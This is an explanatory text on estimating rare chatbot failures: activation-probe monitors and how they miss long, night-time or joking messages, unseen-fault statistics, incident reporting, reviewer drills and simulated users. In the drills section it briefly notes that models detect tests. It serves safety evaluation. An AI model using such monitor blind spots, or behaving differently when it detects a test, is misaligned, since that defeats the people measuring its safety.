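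### Probes for high-stakes conversations

Running a large language model over every logged conversation takes a lot of compute. A probe is a classifier that needs much less. It is a small formula that computes a score from a model's activations, the internal numbers the model produces as it processes a conversation and uses to compute its reply. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences.

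GPT-4o wrote the training examples, while the test sets included medical dialogues and messages about mental health. On these different data, the probes on average scored a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation above a randomly chosen low-stakes one more than 91% of the time. They used about a millionth of the computation of the language models they were compared with.

The average overstates how well the probes would count high-stakes conversations. When McKenzie and colleagues let the best probe wrongly flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, it caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language model caught 55%.

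Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 night-time conversations are high-stakes. With those error rates, the probe flags 430 of them and 990 others, or 1.42% of the total. A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them:

true share ≈ (flagged share − 1%) ÷ (43% − 1%) = 0.42% ÷ 42% = 1%

But suppose tired people write unlike the training examples, and at night the probe catches only 20% of high-stakes conversations. It then flags 1.19% of all nighttime conversations, and the same formula gives the developer an estimate of 0.45% for the high-stakes share, less than half the true rate. A classifier trained on calm examples can therefore miss many of the conversations she needs it to find.

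McKenzie and colleagues saw smaller errors of this kind. The word "emergency" caused their probe to give a high score to a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors. Humour sometimes lowered the score of a dangerous message, which matters because people in distress also make jokes. The researchers had removed ambiguous examples from the training and test data, so their results apply to fairly clear cases.

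Two studies from October 2026 give different impressions of how well such probes carry over to new data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on McKenzie and colleagues' examples, using an 8-billion-parameter model. The best scored 0.996 on similar examples but only 0.774 on real conversations. McKenzie and colleagues' probe had scored about 0.96 on the same conversations with a 70-billion-parameter model. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that model size explains the difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because McKenzie and colleagues' probe still averaged 0.887 across their test sets with an 8-billion-parameter model.

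Checkervarty (2026) reports more encouraging results in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*. Probes trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation typically scored 0.98 on other kinds when a language model had written the conversations, and 0.87 when the data came from existing datasets. If that holds generally, a developer doesn't need examples of every condition to build a useful probe. But Checkervarty cut conversations off at 1,024 tokens (several hundred words), so the result is weak evidence of how probes would perform on a conversation with two hundred messages.

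*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that probes for detecting hacking requests did badly on long inputs after training on short ones. New designs did better on long inputs, but conversations with several turns remained a partly unsolved problem.

A few labelled examples from the setting where a probe is used can improve it a lot. McKenzie and colleagues' probes improved with only 32 such examples, half of them high-stakes. The developer can't rely on the old probe to find high-stakes examples among the night-time conversations, because it would pick the ones it already detects. If 1% of those conversations are high-stakes, she would have to read about 1,600 at random to find 16.

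### Estimating how much nobody has seen

After the comparison, the developer still doesn't know how many kinds of failure are missing from both the logs and the tests. She can estimate the number with two old statistical methods.

The first comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose the developer has recorded 500 failures and sorted them into types, and 25 of the types have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is

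25 ÷ 500 = 5%

To see why, we can remove each failure from the collection in turn and check whether its type still occurs among the other 499. For 25 of the 500, it does not. Each of those 25 would have surprised someone who had seen only the rest, so about 5% of the failures are surprises.

The estimate depends on how finely she sorts the failures. If she treats "wrong dose of a sleeping tablet" and "wrong dose of a painkiller" as separate types, more types will occur only once and the estimate will rise. It measures the share of future failures that will be of new types, but not how many new types there are or how harmful they will be.

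Capture-recapture, which biologists use to count fish in a lake, estimates the number of types. Suppose one team finds 40 faults and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The first team had already found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of all faults, and that came to 40, the total is

40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 58 different faults, so about 42 remain.

This calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If both teams use the same obvious prompts, they will find the same obvious faults, and with 24 in common, the estimate falls to 50, fewer than the 58 faults in the original example. If one team tests only medical questions and the other mostly programming, they might find only two faults in common, and the estimate rises to 600.

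Neither method can correct for data that all comes from calm conditions. Two teams can agree closely because they both left out the same conditions. Suppose the chatbot has another 100 faults that appear only in very long conversations at night, and neither team tests any. The teams still find 40 and 30 faults with 12 in common, so the estimate is still 100 when the true number is 200.

The Good-Turing estimate fails in the same way. If all 500 recorded failures come from short daytime conversations, the 5% is the estimated chance that the next failure in such a conversation is of a new type. Suppose 30% of all failures happen in long conversations at night, and half of those are of new types. The chance that the next failure is new is then 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50%, or 18.5%. This is the missing-kind problem from the forecasts of worst failures.

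The developer can make the estimates more useful by choosing two sources that differ as much as possible, such as a red team and letters from users. The formula will still be unreliable, because the sources don't have the same chance of finding each fault. But if most faults in the letters are unknown to the red team, she knows that its tests miss a lot, whatever total the formula gives.

### Incident reports and testimony

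Companies learn about some problems from people who noticed them, even when the companies didn't sample the conversations. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide such incidents into harm events and near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. It is a near miss, for example, if a chatbot tells a man to double his dose of sleeping tablets and his wife stops him.

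Aviation has collected reports of near misses for decades. Pilots can send them to a system that NASA runs for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Wei and Heim consider it the best model for voluntary reporting, partly because pilots trust NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can keep pilots' names secret. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues add that reporting also protects people from FAA penalties such as losing their flying certificate.

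Medicine has adverse-event systems, which collect reports of harm from drugs and devices after they go on sale. In the United States, manufacturers must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and patients and doctors can do so voluntarily. Gailmard and colleagues point out that the FDA doesn't have to specify the risks beforehand. This is the main appeal for the developer, because people can report a condition that she never put in her table.

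The FDA's approach also shows a trade-off between limiting an agency's workload and catching unfamiliar problems. Gailmard and colleagues recommend that compulsory reporting for AI begin with narrowly defined, severe events, because broad rules would overwhelm an agency with minor complaints. They are probably right about the workload, but a narrow definition covers only events that somebody has already thought of. Unfamiliar problems are therefore more likely to turn up in the voluntary reports they also recommend. Those reports are incomplete, because many people never send one even when the law protects them.

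Incident reporting systems for AI are new. By Wei and Heim's count, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025, and the European rules were not yet in force. Volunteers run public databases of AI incidents, but they lack the industry's cooperation, and the entries often lack the details needed to learn from a case. Some developers had no channel for users to report harm, and existing forms did not always include a question about what had happened.

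Reports can't give a failure rate, or even reliably show which condition is worse. If one in ten people harmed during the day report it, but only one in fifty harmed at night do, then twenty daytime reports represent 200 harmed people and ten night-time reports represent 500. News coverage can also increase the number of reports even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

Somebody also has to recognise a failure before they can report it. A pilot knows when another aircraft has come too close, but a man whose chatbot has agreed for weeks that his family is plotting against him may think the conversations went very well. People who died can't report, and testimony such as Ajmani and colleagues' 53 accounts comes from those who recovered.

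Other people may notice what the user does not. Wei and Heim describe how American authorities learn about pesticide poisoning from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and hospitals, because none of them sees every case. Relatives, emergency doctors and crisis counsellors could also report on chatbots. Their reports would be biased towards people who have relatives or who reach a hospital, but the company's logs are biased in a different way, so the reports could reveal cases that don't show up in the logs.

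### Drills

In a drill, the developer creates the rare condition and watches what happens. To test an agent, she can run it in a copy of a real workplace and make the search tool return last week's results without an error message. To test reviewers, she can slip invented conversations into their queue at different hours. She knows which of the invented conversations are dangerous, so she can calculate the reviewers' miss rate directly, which she can't do from ordinary logs.

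Suppose reviewers in a drill miss 10 of 100 staged cases by day and 25 of 100 at night. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The drill would provide direct evidence about night-time review of AI systems, where so far we have only analogies with other work.

Staged cases should be hard enough to tell good reviewers from bad ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how much this matters for tests of models. If 90% of unsafe models fail a test and only 10% of safe ones do, a single pass divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. A tester who had thought safe and unsafe equally likely would then put the chance of unsafe at 10%. To get equally strong evidence from ordinary prompts, a tester trying to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure. If safe and unsafe models both fail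 a test 90% of the time, a pass provides no evidence of safety. Likewise, a staged case that every reviewer catches, however tired, provides no evidence about which reviewers are good.

Drills have biases too. Somebody has to invent the cases, so they come from the developer's existing table. Reviewers may also learn to recognise staged conversations, much as models detect tests. If a drill raises the share of dangerous conversations from one in 1,000 to one in 50, reviewers may become more alert than on an ordinary night. Staging fewer cases over a longer period would reduce this effect, but the results would take months.

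A staged case also takes a reviewer's time away from real people. If each takes two minutes and two reviewers are on duty, ten staged cases in one hour use a sixth of their time. The company should stop a drill when the queue grows, and make sure nobody calls an ambulance for an invented user. It can tell reviewers that there will be drills, without saying when. If it punishes people for mistakes in drills, they may start to flag everything, and the drill will no longer measure their usual work.

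### The costs of observing and simulating

The developer knows least about the rarest cells of the table, and privacy is also hardest to protect there. A conversation about self-harm at 4 a.m., in a language that few people speak, may identify its writer even after software removes the name. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing only summaries, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with Transluce, but a summary omits anything that nobody chose to count.

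Being observed can also change what people write. A third of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents had turned to a chatbot because they feared a person's judgement. If such users learn that staff read conversations about crises, some may say less or stop writing, and the most serious cases would become even scarcer in the data. Reading an old conversation can't help the person who wrote it, but a company that reads conversations as they happen takes on a duty to respond when someone is in danger.

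Reading these conversations can harm reviewers. One of Khlaaf's examples of hazards is a person who labels hateful material about their own gender identity and may develop lasting mental illness as a result. With the error rates from the earlier example, about 30% of the conversations a probe flags are really high-stakes, so a developer who wants 300 of them needs reviewers to read about 1,000. Without the probe they would have to read 30,000, but they read 300 distressing conversations either way. The developer can spread these over more reviewers and limit the hours each one spends on them, which costs money.

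Simulation avoids most of these harms because it puts no one in danger and no one's secrets at risk. The developer can also fill an empty cell with thousands of conversations. Reviewers may still find the text upsetting, and some of it is unsafe to publish. *SAFE-Teen* withholds its full scenarios and transcripts because some contain requests for suicide methods or disclosures of abuse.

Simulation is limited because simulated users don't behave like real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared the two using 10,000 real conversations about coding and writing. Simulated users did things that real users rarely do and left out things that real users do. This is sometimes desirable, according to the paper, and a tester may well want more crises than occur in real traffic. The comparison covered only English conversations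 about everyday tasks, and the gap could be larger for people in crisis.

Adding real examples to a simulator helps only if the examples include the missing condition. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* gave a language model up to four real users' profiles and had it write new ones with different content but similar layers of defensiveness. If the real profiles come from logs without acute crises, the new ones may be varied and realistic but still not show how a person in acute crisis holds back or opens up.

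To protect privacy and limit harm, the developer should do most of the measuring in simulation and observe real users only for what simulation can't do: finding new conditions and checking whether the simulated ones are realistic. A few real conversations, from users who agreed to share them, can be enough to add a row to the table. A developer who learns of the code that one of Ash's users invented for self-harm can have simulated users invent hundreds of other codes and measure how often the chatbot misses them, without reading any more private messages. She would still need a few real coded conversations that she had not used to build the simulation, to check whether the simulated failure rate applies to real people.
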